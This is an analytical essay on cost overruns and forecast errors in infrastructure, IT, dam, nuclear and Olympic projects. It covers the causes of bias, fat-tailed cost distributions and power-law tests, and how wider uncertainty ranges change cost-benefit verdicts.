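The method can be checked against the published traffic shares. The bell curve gives 87 percent for rail passengers, close to the actual 84, but 66 percent for road traffic, well above the actual 50. The road estimate is probably too high because a few very large errors widen the standard deviation, while traffic on most roads is closer to forecast. The estimated shares for costs may be too high for the same reason.

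Even if all of these figures are too high by as much as the road traffic figure, between a third and a half of projects would still miss a corrected forecast by more than 20 percent. About half of those misses would be in the sponsor's favour. Costs would then exceed the range of a 20 percent test around a corrected base case for roughly one road in six and one bridge or tunnel in four. A test around an uncorrected base case would do far worse, since the average rail overrun was more than 40 percent.

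The spread of forecast errors also affects how projects rank. Flyvbjerg argues that the large standard deviations show that errors differ between projects, so decision makers are likely to choose inferior ones. He is responding to some planners' argument that the best project still ranks first if every forecast is wrong by the same margin. The two irrigation schemes in the first section showed how small a difference can change the ranking.

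Sponsors have sometimes told investors to expect much smaller errors. When Eurotunnel, the owner of the Channel Tunnel, first sold shares to the public, it described 10 percent as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction cost 80 percent more than budgeted.

### Countries with smaller errors

Several national samples have much smaller average overruns. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, an appendix that collects earlier studies, lists these among others:

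| Sample | Projects | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian roads, 1992–95 | 620 | 7.9% |
| Norwegian roads, study from 2014 | 434 | 10.1% |
| Swedish roads, study from 2011 | 102 | 11.1% after inflation |
| Swedish railways, study from 2011 | 65 | 21.1% after inflation |
| Korean roads, study from 2008 | 138 | 10.7% after inflation, 28.6% before |
| Korean railways, study from 2008 | 16 | 47.6% after inflation, 81.0% before |
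| Software projects in three Dutch organizations | 1,091 | zero or below |

The Korean figures depend heavily on how inflation is treated. Organizational practice explains at least part of the Dutch result. In the organization with the most projects, estimators aimed at the maximum cost, while those who allocated the money made cuts and seldom approved more. Software teams can also stay within a budget by delivering less than they promised, which is harder for bridge builders. The appendix lists only averages for these samples, so their spread and the share outside 20 percent are unknown. An average overrun of 8 percent could include many projects far above and below their estimates.

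Some agencies' estimates have improved. The same appendix lists an average overrun of 124 percent for US Army Corps of Engineers water projects from before 1951, and about zero for those from 1954 to 1960. Norway later brought in outside experts to check initial cost estimates, and the economist James Odeck and colleagues found that overruns dropped sharply. These cases are evidence against Flyvbjerg's finding that estimates have not improved over time, though an average over many countries can stay flat while a few agencies improve.

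The most detailed recent evidence comes from Sweden. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson 2024) follows 292 investments through the national plans of 2010 to 2022, and compares final costs with late estimates for projects finished between 2004 and 2022. It tracks every project from its first appearance in a plan, whereas such studies often cover only projects whose records happen to survive. Jonas Eliasson works at Linköping University and at the Swedish Transport Administration, which prepares the plans. He published a revised version of the paper in a journal in 2025.

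After the go-ahead decision, costs rose by only about 7 percent on average. Before that, projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next became 28 percent more expensive. Most projects' costs changed little, and a minority with extreme increases accounted for most of the average increase. Eliasson also adjusted for construction prices, which rose 15 percent between the 2018 and 2022 plans, while general prices rose 7 percent. The Swedish increases would therefore look larger if adjusted only for general inflation.

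In *Cost overruns in Swedish transport projects*, Lundberg, Jenpanitsub and Pyddoke (2011) found that projects costing less than 100 million kronor had much higher percentage overruns than larger ones and contributed a large share of the total overrun. A narrow sensitivity range is therefore not necessarily safe for a small, routine project.

The Swedish National Audit Office reported in *Large and systematic cost increases in government infrastructure investments* (2021) that neither the government nor the Transport Administration communicated the cost increases that arose during a project. It recommended that the government reconsider projects whose costs rise significantly and decide whether to drop them. Another agency, Transport Analysis, is following up the administration's efforts to control costs, and published its second interim report, *Review of the Swedish Transport Administration's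 Cost-Control Efforts*, in 2025.

### Which estimate counts as the forecast

The Swedish figures show why researchers disagree about the size of overruns. Combining the 28 percent increase during planning with the 7 percent increase after the go-ahead gives 1.28 × 1.07 = 1.37, even if costs did not change between late planning and the go-ahead. Swedish costs therefore exceeded forecasts by 7 percent when measured from the go-ahead and by about 37 percent when measured from early planning, which is close to the 39 percent that Flyvbjerg and Bester found worldwide.

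Researchers argued in 2018 and 2019 over which estimate to compare final costs with. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui stressed that planners deliberately change projects during planning and design. A road that gains an interchange and a longer bridge is a different road, so its final cost is weak evidence about the quality of the first estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the right estimate is the one decision makers relied on when they chose to build. They follow a rule from the economist Don Pickrell's study of American urban rail lines, which excludes forecasts issued after the decision because they did not influence it. Flyvbjerg and Bester add that some rival studies mixed incompatible baseline estimates and dropped extreme cases without good reason, and they dismiss that work as "junk science".

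Design changes explain some overruns, but an appraisal exists to inform a decision, and sponsors need to know that a project approved at 100 can end up costing 140, whatever the reason. If the extra money bought extra benefits, those belong in the comparison too, which is one reason to measure both costs and benefits.

Pickrell's rule is hard to apply because the real decision may come long before the formal one. In Sweden, a project must pass three decision points before construction, and the government can drop it at any of them. But each revision of the national plan removes fewer than a handful of projects, and often none. Eliasson concludes that projects are effectively locked in when they first enter a plan, on the basis of early and uncertain estimates. If so, the early estimate is the one to use under Pickrell's rule, and the small overrun after the formal go-ahead is falsely reassuring.

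The Sydney Opera House is an extreme example. The first estimate was 7.2 million Australian dollars, the estimate at the start of construction was 9.76 million, and the final cost was 103 million. Without adjusting for inflation, the final cost was about 14 times the first estimate and about 11 times the second.

Costs are not always more stable during construction than during planning. Eliasson cites an Italian study that found large overruns during construction, while the public authorities had tended to overestimate how much money they would need. Generous budgets may have given contractors room to ask for more. An analyst who applies an error rate from past projects therefore has to use projects with similar institutions and estimates made at the same planning stage.

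Outsiders cannot settle these questions by re-examining the largest dataset, because it is not openly accessible. Välilä notes that it has grown to more than 16,000 projects, and that the published articles do not give the exact price indices or exchange rates used. Flyvbjerg and Bester rejected about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data they came across, often because the starting year or price level was unclear. This suggests care, but others cannot repeat the sorting or calculate the spread within each project type. The Norwegian and Swedish samples are smaller, but each comes from one country's road or transport projects, where the same definitions are easier to apply throughout.

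Flyvbjerg and Bester expect the true errors to be worse than their figures because owners of badly run projects often release no data. But the best-known overruns attract the most attention from researchers and the press, which could make errors look larger than they are. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

### Optimism, deliberate understatement or selection

Researchers also disagree about why forecasts err in the same direction. The psychological explanation is that planners are sincerely optimistic. They picture the project going well and give too little weight to how similar projects went, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy. The political explanation is that promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits because the projects that look best on paper get funded.

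Flyvbjerg rejected a third possibility, honest technical error. If forecasters were just imprecise, their errors should scatter around zero, but the average error was clearly different from zero in four out of five groups of forecasts, all but road traffic. Better data and methods should also have made forecasts more accurate, but Flyvbjerg found no improvement over 70 years of cost estimates or 30 years of traffic forecasts.

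Flyvbjerg and Bester describe a conversation with the chief executive of a company that had built a high-speed railway over budget. The executive blamed delays, difficult ground and rising prices. They replied that all three are ordinary on such a project, and that the real error was assuming they would be mild. This is a persuasive criticism of the forecast, but it does not show whether the forecasters believed it.

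A few cases provide direct evidence of deception. Executives who misled investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud. Investors have also taken traffic forecasters to court, for example over Sydney's Lane Cove toll tunnel, which went bankrupt after drawing less than half the expected traffic. Such cases prove that deliberate understatement happens, but not how much of the average error it causes.

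Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed that Flyvbjerg's argument against honest error has a gap, because choosing projects by their estimated cost can produce overruns even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose ten towns each want a bypass that would really cost 100. Honest but imprecise engineers estimate five at 80 and five at 120. The government can afford only five and picks those with the lowest estimates. Each then overruns by 25 percent, although nobody was optimistic or dishonest. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize by the most.

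In their general version, X is a project's true payoff and Y its forecast payoff. The forecasts are unbiased over all candidates, so the average error is zero:

E(Y − X) = 0

If projects with a higher Y are more likely to go ahead, the average error among the chosen ones is nevertheless positive:

E(Y − X | chosen) > 0

The error grows as the selection becomes stricter, because a project then needs a luckier forecast to get through.

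Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the effect could be, using 461 candidates for the Swedish transport plan of 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to create forecasts, and picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast BCR. Random errors with a standard deviation of 30 percent produced average cost and benefit errors of about 15 percent among the chosen projects, and a standard deviation of 50 percent produced errors of about 30 percent. When they used a larger pool with random errors of 40 percent and chose only one candidate in ten, the average cost error was nearly 40 percent.

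Selection could explain the road overruns more easily than the rail overruns. In Flyvbjerg's data, road costs overran by an average of 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 30 percent, so selection alone could account for most of the overrun. Rail costs overran by an average of 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 38 percent. Selection could produce an overrun close to that if promoters had built one candidate line in ten, but only about 20 percent if they had built one in five. The comparison is rough because the spread among finished projects can differ from the spread among all candidates, and nobody counts the discarded ones.

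Errors in rail passenger forecasts are much harder to explain by random error. Actual traffic averaged less than half the forecast, a far larger gap than the simulations produce at plausible levels of random error, so optimism or deliberate overstatement probably played a large part.

In the World Bank data, returns fell furthest below appraisal on the projects with the highest appraised returns, a pattern that selection would create. Optimism that grows with the appraised return would produce the same pattern, and Pohl and Mihaljek thought that their colleagues' appraisals had become more optimistic during the 1970s. Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that selection probably affects any database of finished projects, and that statistical methods can seldom remove this effect. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that their simulations do not rule out deliberate misrepresentation.

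The explanations call for different remedies. Penalties for misleading forecasts could discourage promoters from understating costs on purpose, but they would not reduce a winner's curse among honest estimates. Raising the pass mark would make the winner's curse worse, because the average error among the approved projects would increase. Adding the same percentage to every cost estimate would make the total budget more realistic, but if the number of projects to choose were fixed, the same projects would be chosen. Even so, in the simulations the projects with the highest forecast BCRs had much better true BCRs than a random selection, including when the forecasts were very inaccurate.

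## Fat tails and how to recognise them in project data

Bias and spread describe forecast errors well as long as no single project can change them much, which is not true of hydroelectric dams. The Canadian *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) covers 269 dams, with an average cost overrun of 96 percent and a median of 32 percent. The worst, Visegrad in Bosnia, overran by 5,142 percent, and without it the average drops to 77 percent. To judge how far a cost might overrun, an analyst needs to know the shape of the distribution's far end, its tail.

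### Thin, lognormal and power-law tails

In a thin-tailed distribution, very large values are so improbable that they hardly affect the average. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the usual example, and human height roughly follows it. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, note that even the most unusual heights lie within about a factor of two of the average.

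A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This tends to happen when separate influences multiply, for example when a design change raises a project's cost by 15 percent and higher wages then add 10 percent to the new total. The upper tail is longer than the bell curve's, but each further doubling of the cost is less likely than the one before.

In a power law, each further doubling is equally likely. Let X be a project's actual cost divided by its forecast cost, and let m be the value at which the tail begins. For any x above m,

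P(X above x) = (m / x)^alpha

where alpha, the tail exponent, sets how fast the tail thins. The formula gives the probability for a project that is already in the tail, so for a project picked from the whole group the analyst multiplies it by the share of projects in the tail.

Suppose 10 percent of projects cost more than twice their estimate, and the tail begins there (m = 2). If alpha is 2, then 10 percent × (2/4)² = 2.5 percent of projects, or one in 40, cost more than four times their estimate. A bell curve with an average of 1 and the same 10 percent above 2 has a standard deviation of 0.78. Four times the estimate is then 3.8 standard deviations above the average, and about 0.006 percent of projects, or one in 17,000, cost more than that. The table adds a lognormal with a median of 1 and two other power laws.

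| Distribution | Above 2 times the estimate | Above 4 times | Above 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 0.006% | practically none |
| Lognormal | 10% | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| Power law, alpha = 3 | 10% | 1.3% | 0.16% |
| Power law, alpha = 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Power law, alpha = 1 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

When alpha is 2, a quarter of the projects that pass any given level in the tail also pass twice that level. In the lognormal case, about one in 19 of the projects that have doubled will double again, and only one in 86 of those will double a third time.

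Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as the tails of lognormals and power laws do. "Fat-tailed" is a narrower term. Many writers reserve it for power laws, but some also apply it to lognormals wide enough for rare extremes to strongly affect the average. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020), in *Regression to the Tail*, a study of the Olympic Games, count a lognormal as fat-tailed when the standard deviation of the logarithm exceeds 0.4. The lognormal in the table has a value of 0.54, so it would count as fat-tailed by their definition.

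### When the variance and the mean are infinite

To see why alpha matters so much, divide the tail into bands, from 2 to 4 times the estimate, from 4 to 8, from 8 to 16 and so on. Each band holds 2^−alpha times as many projects as the band before it, and those projects cost twice as much. The band's contribution to the average cost is therefore

2 × 2^−alpha = 2^(1 − alpha)

times the contribution of the band before. If alpha is 2, each band adds half as much as the last and the total is finite. If alpha is 1, every band adds the same amount, and because the bands never stop, the mean is infinite. Below 1, each band adds more than the last.

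The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Squared costs quadruple from one band to the next, so the factor becomes 2^(2 − alpha), and the variance is infinite when alpha is 2 or less.

When alpha is above 1, the average cost of the projects in the tail is

alpha × m / (alpha − 1)

In the example, with m = 2, the average is 3 times the estimate for an alpha of 3, 4 times for an alpha of 2, 8.7 times for 1.3 and 22 times for 1.1. When alpha is near 1, a small error in it produces a large error in the average.

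Any actual set of projects has a finite average and variance. An infinite mean therefore shows up in the data as an average that never settles as more projects are added, because an occasional new extreme pushes it up.

Published exponents follow two conventions that are easy to confuse. The formula above and all the exponents below use the one for P(X above x), the chance of a value above x. Clauset and colleagues instead define alpha by the probability density, the chance of a value near x, which makes it one higher, so an exponent of 2.3 in their convention is an alpha of 1.3 here. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026) gives the right condition for an infinite mean but confuses the two conventions in the supporting integral, using the tail formula where the density belongs.

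### How researchers test for a power law

The oldest test is a graph. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log P = alpha × log m − alpha × log x

so on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −alpha. The trouble is that other distributions look nearly straight too. Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three could pass for power laws. Reading the slope off the graph is also unreliable. When they fitted a line to a histogram of 10,000 values from a power law with an alpha of 1.5, they got 0.39, which would have turned a finite mean into an infinite one.

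They recommend a longer procedure. The analyst first has to decide where the tail begins. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary projects that do not follow the power law, while one that is too high discards scarce data. For each candidate threshold, a computer fits a power law and measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The analyst keeps the threshold with the smallest gap.

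For a given threshold, the method of maximum likelihood picks the alpha that makes the observed data most probable. With n projects in the tail and cost ratios x_1 to x_n, the answer is

alpha = n / Σ ln(x_i / m)

with a standard error of about alpha / √n. Suppose five projects cost 2.2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 8 times their estimates and m is 2. The logarithms add up to 2.80, so alpha is 5 / 2.80 = 1.8, with a standard error of 0.8. If the last project had cost 16 times its estimate instead of 8, alpha would be 1.4. Five projects cannot show whether the variance is infinite, or even whether the mean is. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values for a usable alpha and about 1,000 in the tail for a reliable threshold.

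The analyst next tests the fit by drawing many artificial samples from the fitted power law and counting how many stray from it at least as far as the real data do. If no more than a tenth do, the analyst rejects the power law. A pass means only that the data are consistent with a power law, and small samples seldom provide enough evidence to reject one. The last step therefore compares the power law with a rival, usually the lognormal, to see which makes the data more probable and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

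### Five thousand IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest application of this procedure to projects. The researchers collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies through freedom-of-information requests, and the rest from the 29 companies, out of 367 approached, that agreed to share their records. They had both the estimated and the final cost for 4,677 projects.

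The median project finished on budget, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. The power law fitted best above a threshold of twice the estimate, and 495 projects, or 10.6 percent, lay above it. The published share is 26.5 percent, which cannot refer to all 4,677 projects. The tail exponent, alpha, was 1.3, so the fitted distribution has a finite mean and infinite variance. It implies that 4.3 percent of all projects cost more than four times their estimate, compared with 2.5 percent in the worked example. The power law passed two tests of fit.

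The evidence against a lognormal is uneven. A direct comparison strongly favoured the power law, but it covered every project that went over budget, including those below twice their estimate, where the researchers had found that the power law fitted poorly. A second test rejected the lognormal only for the hundred or so projects that cost more than ten times their estimate. The change in alpha is more convincing. With a lognormal tail, alpha should rise as the threshold rises, but it fell from 2.2 for all projects over budget to 1.3 for those above twice their estimate, and was below 1 for thresholds between 7.1 and 18.8.

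The estimates below 1 rest on few projects, however. Under the fitted curve, about 95 projects are above 7.1 times the estimate and about 27 are above 18.8 times. Some of them may be tiny. The largest overrun in the data was on a small piece of workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and ended up costing $425,000. It adds 6 percentage points to the sample's average overrun, though the loss is too small to bankrupt a sponsor. Small projects do not explain the whole tail, since the researchers found much the same shape among small, medium and large projects.

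*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists IT overruns, alongside earthquakes and pandemics, among the phenomena whose alpha can be 1 or less, without noting that for IT this was true only at the far end of the tail. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) compared 23 project types in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* and found that only IT had an alpha of 1 or less. The drop from 1.3 could be due to a higher threshold or to the change of sample.

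The 2022 study also proposed a cause, which is that components of large IT systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can spread to others. The researchers simulated a system of 300 components. About half had no dependants, most of the others had between one and five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each run, one random component overran by a random amount, up to 280 times its normal cost, and passed the same overrun on to its dependants, which passed it on to theirs. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs roughly followed a power law with an alpha of 1.5.

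This shows that dependence can turn one local problem into a very large overrun. It is weaker evidence for a power law. The simulated tail began only at 28.7 times the budget, far above the threshold of 2 in the real data, and a run could reach that level only if trouble spread to about 30 components. The test of fit gave a p-value of 0.07, which the researchers accepted, but the procedure they followed rejects a power law at 0.1 or below. They acknowledge that they had no data on real dependencies to test the mechanism.

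### The Olympic Games, dams and nuclear plants

The Olympics have the worst record of regular cost overruns. In the 2020 study, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn found usable figures for 19 Games between 1960 and 2016, and every one cost more than its bid estimated. Adjusted for inflation, the average overrun was 172 percent, the median was 118 percent, and the largest was 720 percent, at Montreal in 1976. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) extends the record to 2024, which gives an average of 159 percent.

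Thin-tailed distributions did not fit these overruns, but a lognormal did, as did power laws with an alpha between 1.2 and 1.7, depending on the version. The comparison tests could not distinguish the lognormal from the power laws, as expected with only 19 observations. Under the fitted lognormal, about one Games in 107 would overrun by more than Montreal did, compared with one in 12 under the power law with an alpha of 1.2. Montreal was one of the 19 Games in the sample, but even under the lognormal, a sample of that size has about a one in six chance of containing an overrun that large.

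The expected cost depends heavily on the choice of distribution. The mean cost of a Games is 2.69 times its bid under the lognormal, and 3.59 and 8.46 times under the two power laws. The last figure looks too high, because the formula for the mean gives 6.1 with the published threshold and alpha. The paper's abstract also refers to an infinite mean, which would require an alpha of 1 or less, but every estimate of alpha in the text is above 1.

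Cost overruns on large dams are less extreme but still far from thin-tailed. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) reports that costs more than doubled for two dams in ten and more than tripled for one in ten. If the tail follows a power law from twice the estimate upward, those two shares imply an alpha of 1.7. That power law puts 1.3 percent of dams above ten times the estimate, while a lognormal tail through the same two points puts 0.5 percent there. In a sample of 245 dams, that is about three dams compared with one.

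Part of the dams' tail may also come from mixing different populations. The 40 North American dams in that sample overran by 11 percent on average, and the others by 104 percent. Pooling a group with small errors and a group with wide ones produces a distribution with a longer tail than a bell curve, even if neither group has one. The IT researchers checked for this by project size, type, duration and source, but a sample of a few hundred dams allows few such checks.

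For nuclear projects, the published evidence consists mostly of the share of projects whose overruns exceeded a given size. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that about a fifth of nuclear projects overran their budgets by more than 200 to 300 percent, with considerable risk beyond that. A fifth also took more than twice as long as planned, but the tail of the delays was thinner than the tail of the costs. The same is true of IT projects, where alpha is 2.3 for schedules and 1.3 for costs.

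### Project types with thinner tails

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare 11,011 projects of 23 types, measuring every overrun after inflation and from the final investment decision. These are ten of the types, with the number of projects behind each share:

| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Share overrunning by more than 50% | Number of such projects |
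|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2.4% | 1 |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4.0% | 2 |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7.1% | 6 |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 9.6% | 42 |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10.0% | 208 |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18.3% | 979 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37.3% | 112 |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 54.6% | 107 |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76.2% | 16 |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52.0% | 13 |

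A high share of large overruns does not by itself mean a fat tail. IT projects overrun by more than 50 percent half as often as dams, yet the two average overruns are almost equal, because the few IT projects that overrun badly do so by much more. The dam figures also show how much an average can depend on a handful of records. The average overrun for dams is 75 percent here, against 96 percent for the 269 dams in the Canadian report. Adding 31 dams to the same list could hardly have lowered the average that much, even if all of them had cost almost nothing. Either the samples differ or the researchers revised or removed extreme cases such as Visegrad.

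Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the good results at the top of the table to modularity. A solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, so builders learn quickly and a fault in one panel doesn't spread to the others, whereas most nuclear plants and large dams are one-off designs. The researchers found an alpha of 2.63 for pooled solar, wind, transmission and pipeline projects, high enough for a finite mean and variance, and 0.97 for the other 19 types pooled.

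The explanation is plausible, but this test of it is weak. The researchers had no measure of modularity, so they classed the four project types with the lowest average overruns as modular and compared their overruns with those of the other types. Pipelines make up 71 percent of the modular group, and they perform almost exactly like roads, which are in the other group. The alpha of 0.97 is also a poor guide to bridges or railways, because IT projects make up more than half of the other group and IT is the only type with an alpha that low on its own. The researchers ask others to repeat the test with new data.

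It is also not certain that the solar tail is thin. One of the 41 projects overran by more than 50%, and a sample that size would quite often contain no extreme case even if one project in 50 were extreme. An alpha of 2.63 still describes a power law, though a much milder one than the Olympic estimates do.

### Baselines, cancellations and the end of the tail

A baseline that changes every project's cost ratio by the same factor does not change alpha. If every IT project had become 28 percent more expensive before its final estimate, as the Swedish transport projects did during planning, measuring from the earlier estimate would multiply each cost ratio by 1.28. The tail would begin at 2.56 instead of 2, and about 38 percent more projects would lie beyond any level in the tail. Uneven baselines are a bigger problem because if some ratios start from a sketch and others from a signed contract,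 the mixture is wider than either group, and the extra width can look like a fat tail. The 2012 London Olympics, for example, overran by 76 percent after inflation when measured from the bid, but finished slightly below the budget that the organisers set two years after winning.

Cancelled projects are also missing from the record. The IT researchers left them out because organisations rarely track their final costs, and argue that including them would make the results worse. That is probably right for the rate of failure but less clear for the tail of costs. A sponsor who stops the example project after spending 150 loses 150, while one who carries on to 400 and receives benefits worth 156 loses 244. The option to stop therefore limits the loss if sponsors use it. Olympic hosts practically cannot, because they have guaranteed to cover overruns and cannot move the opening date. Denver, which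 withdrew after winning the 1976 Winter Games, is the only city to have abandoned its Games.

Even without a cancellation, no project can cost more than its backers can raise, so every real tail must end somewhere. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes two ways to model this, cutting the distribution off at some level or attaching a thin tail beyond it, but the results vary a great deal with the method. In the worked example, where the tail has an alpha of 1, the average project in the tail costs 4 times its estimate if no project can cost more than 10 times its estimate, and 8 times if the limit is 100. The mean is now finite, but it depends on a limit that nobody has observed.

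### If the tail is only lognormal

The counts in the table of project types do not depend on any fitted curve, so more than half of nuclear plants overran by more than 50 percent whether or not the tail is a power law. An analyst can read a P80 or P90 directly from such records. The warning against the bell curve also applies if the tail is lognormal. In the worked example, the lognormal puts 86 times as many projects above four times the estimate as the bell curve does.

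The lognormal and the power law diverge beyond the range where most samples have data. The worked example sets the P90 of every curve to 2. The cost ratio that 95 percent of projects stay below is then 2.3 for the bell curve, 2.4 for the lognormal and 2.8 for the power law with an alpha of 2. For 99 percent of projects, the ratios are 2.8, 3.5 and 6.3. An analyst therefore has to choose between the lognormal and the power law to estimate the worst case in a hundred, but not to estimate a P80 or P90.

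If the tail is lognormal, the claims about infinite variance and infinite means are false, because every lognormal has a finite mean and variance. The IT researchers' prediction that a larger overrun than any so far will eventually occur would still hold, as it does for any distribution without an upper limit. But the record would grow more slowly as projects were added. Doubling the number of projects raises the expected record by about 70 percent with an alpha of 1.3, and by about 10 percent with the lognormal in the example and several thousand projects.

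## What wider ranges do to project verdicts

An analyst can use the record of past projects to change an appraisal in three ways. Moving the base case corrects for bias. If similar projects cost 43 percent more than forecast on average, the analyst raises the example project's cost from 100 to 143 and recalculates. Widening the range allows for spread, with plausible costs running from, say, 56 to 256. Giving the range a fat tail allows for a small chance of a cost far above that range. The advice to "test wider ranges" can mean any of these changes, but they affect a verdict differently.

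### Why a most likely cost is too low

Some of the bias may come from how analysts set the base case. Pohl and Mihaljek cite Anderson and Quiggin's 1990 argument that appraisals usually put inputs such as cost and construction time at their most likely values, on a "no surprises" basis. Since most surprises on a project are unpleasant, the average outcome is worse than the most likely one, as in the World Bank's example of a small venture.

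With a lognormal distribution, the gap depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of cost:

average cost / most likely cost = e^(1.5 σ²)

If σ is 0.5 and the most likely cost is 100, the average cost is 145, and 69 percent of projects cost more than 100. Costs can therefore overrun by 45 percent on average even when every forecaster correctly names the most likely cost. This is a possible source of bias besides optimism, deception and selection, and it is the simplest to remove because forecasters only have to report the average instead.

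Pohl and Mihaljek suggest leaving the forecasts alone and instead requiring a higher rate of return from riskier types of project, for example 10 percent for transport and 15 percent for farming and industry. This is easy to administer, but a higher rate reduces the present value of distant benefits the most. It therefore penalises a dam that lasts 60 years more than a factory that lasts 15, even if both are equally likely to overrun.

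### Bias, spread and tail in the example project

The effects are easiest to separate if the example project's benefits stay at their forecast value of 156 and only the cost varies. The table starts with a bell curve centred on the forecast of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The wider distribution is a lognormal with a median of 120 and an average of 143. The average matches the observed one, while the median is an illustrative choice. Together they fix σ:

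σ = √(2 × ln(143 / 120)) = 0.59

The project fails if it costs more than its switching value of 156. The chance of that is about one in three, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ln(156 / 120) / 0.59 = 0.45.

| Distribution of cost | Average cost | Chance of failing | Average loss if it fails | Average NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, centred on the forecast | 100 | 0.2% | 6 | +56 |
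| Moved only | 143 | 25% | 12 | +13 |
| Widened only | 100 | 15% | 64 | +56 |
| Moved and widened | 143 | 33% | 87 | +13 |
| Moved and widened, with a power-law tail | 166 | 33% | 156 | −9 |

Moving the base case removes most of the project's margin, but the losses stay small because the cost always stays close to 143. Widening the range without moving its center leaves the average NPV at 56, since low costs offset high ones, but about one project in seven fails, with an average loss of 64.

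The last row keeps the lognormal up to 156 and the one-in-three chance of exceeding 156, but replaces the lognormal above that point with a power law with an alpha of 2. The probability of failure is the same, but the average loss nearly doubles and the average NPV turns negative. An appraisal that reports only the probability of failure would show no difference between the last two rows.

The average BCR is a poor summary of a wide range. In the "moved and widened" row, the BCR at the average cost is 156 / 143 = 1.09. A simulation that calculates a BCR for every possible cost and averages the results gives 1.55, almost the same as the original forecast of 1.56. This happens because a cost of 50 gives a BCR of 3.1, while a cost of 200 lowers it only to 0.78. A 43 percent overrun can therefore leave the average of simulated BCRs almost unchanged, but it will lower the average of simulated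 NPVs.

In a presentation for the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, Fossen (2025) applies spreads from studies of forecast accuracy to an example project, using a standard deviation of 33 percent for both construction cost and users' benefits. The project fails in 18 percent of cases if both distributions are centred on its forecasts. It fails in 45 percent if the analyst first moves the base case to the average over all projects in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data (a cost of 139 and benefits of 147), so correcting the bias matters more here than adding the spread.

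Welde, Tveter and Odeck (2024) simulated three road projects 1,000 times each in *Nytte-kostnadsanalyser*, a Norwegian article on the uncertainty of cost-benefit results. One project, with a forecast loss of 2.5 kroner per krone of public money, failed in every run, so a wide range did not change its verdict. Another, with a forecast gain of 0.2 kroner per krone, failed in about 30 percent of the runs.

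The result for the third project, with a forecast gain of 0.8, is unclear. The article puts its chance of failure at over 30 percent, but the range it gives for the net gain, from about −0.1 at the tenth percentile to +1.2 at the ninetieth, implies a chance only slightly above 10 percent. Either figure would be useful to a minister who would otherwise see a single positive forecast. *Accounting for uncertainties in cost-benefit analyses of road projects* (Tveter, Welde and Odeck, 2025) concludes from similar simulations that decision makers who see ranges may choose differently from those who see only point estimates.

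### The example project at the observed averages

The example project passed every 20 percent test, but at the average errors over Flyvbjerg and Bester's eight project types (1.43 for cost and 0.83 for benefits) it fails:

BCR = (0.83 × 156.2) / (1.43 × 100) = 0.91

This calculation sets the base case to the average outcome instead of testing a range. The usual tests missed the failure because the largest cost increase they included was less than half the average increase.

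Dividing the cost ratio by the benefit ratio gives 1.43 / 0.83 = 1.72, so forecast BCRs were 72 percent too high at these averages. A project with average errors therefore needs a forecast BCR of 1.72 to break even. The table repeats the calculation for each type.

| Errors typical of | Forecast BCR too high by | Example project's BCR |
|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 236% | 0.47 |
| Dams | 120% | 0.71 |
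| Rail | 112% | 0.74 |
| Tunnels | 68% | 0.93 |
| Power plants | 45% | 1.08 |
| Bridges | 38% | 1.14 |
| Buildings | 37% | 1.14 |
| Roads | 29% | 1.21 |
| Average over projects | 48% | 1.06 |
| Average over types | 72% | 0.91 |

The example project passes if its errors are typical of roads and fails if they are typical of railways. Its forecasts are the same in every row, so the verdict depends on the choice of reference class.

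Flyvbjerg and Bester summarise these errors by saying that a typical BCR is overestimated by about 50 to 200 percent, depending on the type of investment. Only dams, rail and tunnels fall within that range. Bus rapid transit is above it, based on a handful of schemes, and the four types below it include about two thirds of the projects with cost data. The ratios are approximate because few projects have data on both costs and benefits, so each row largely compares the costs of one set of projects with the benefits of another.

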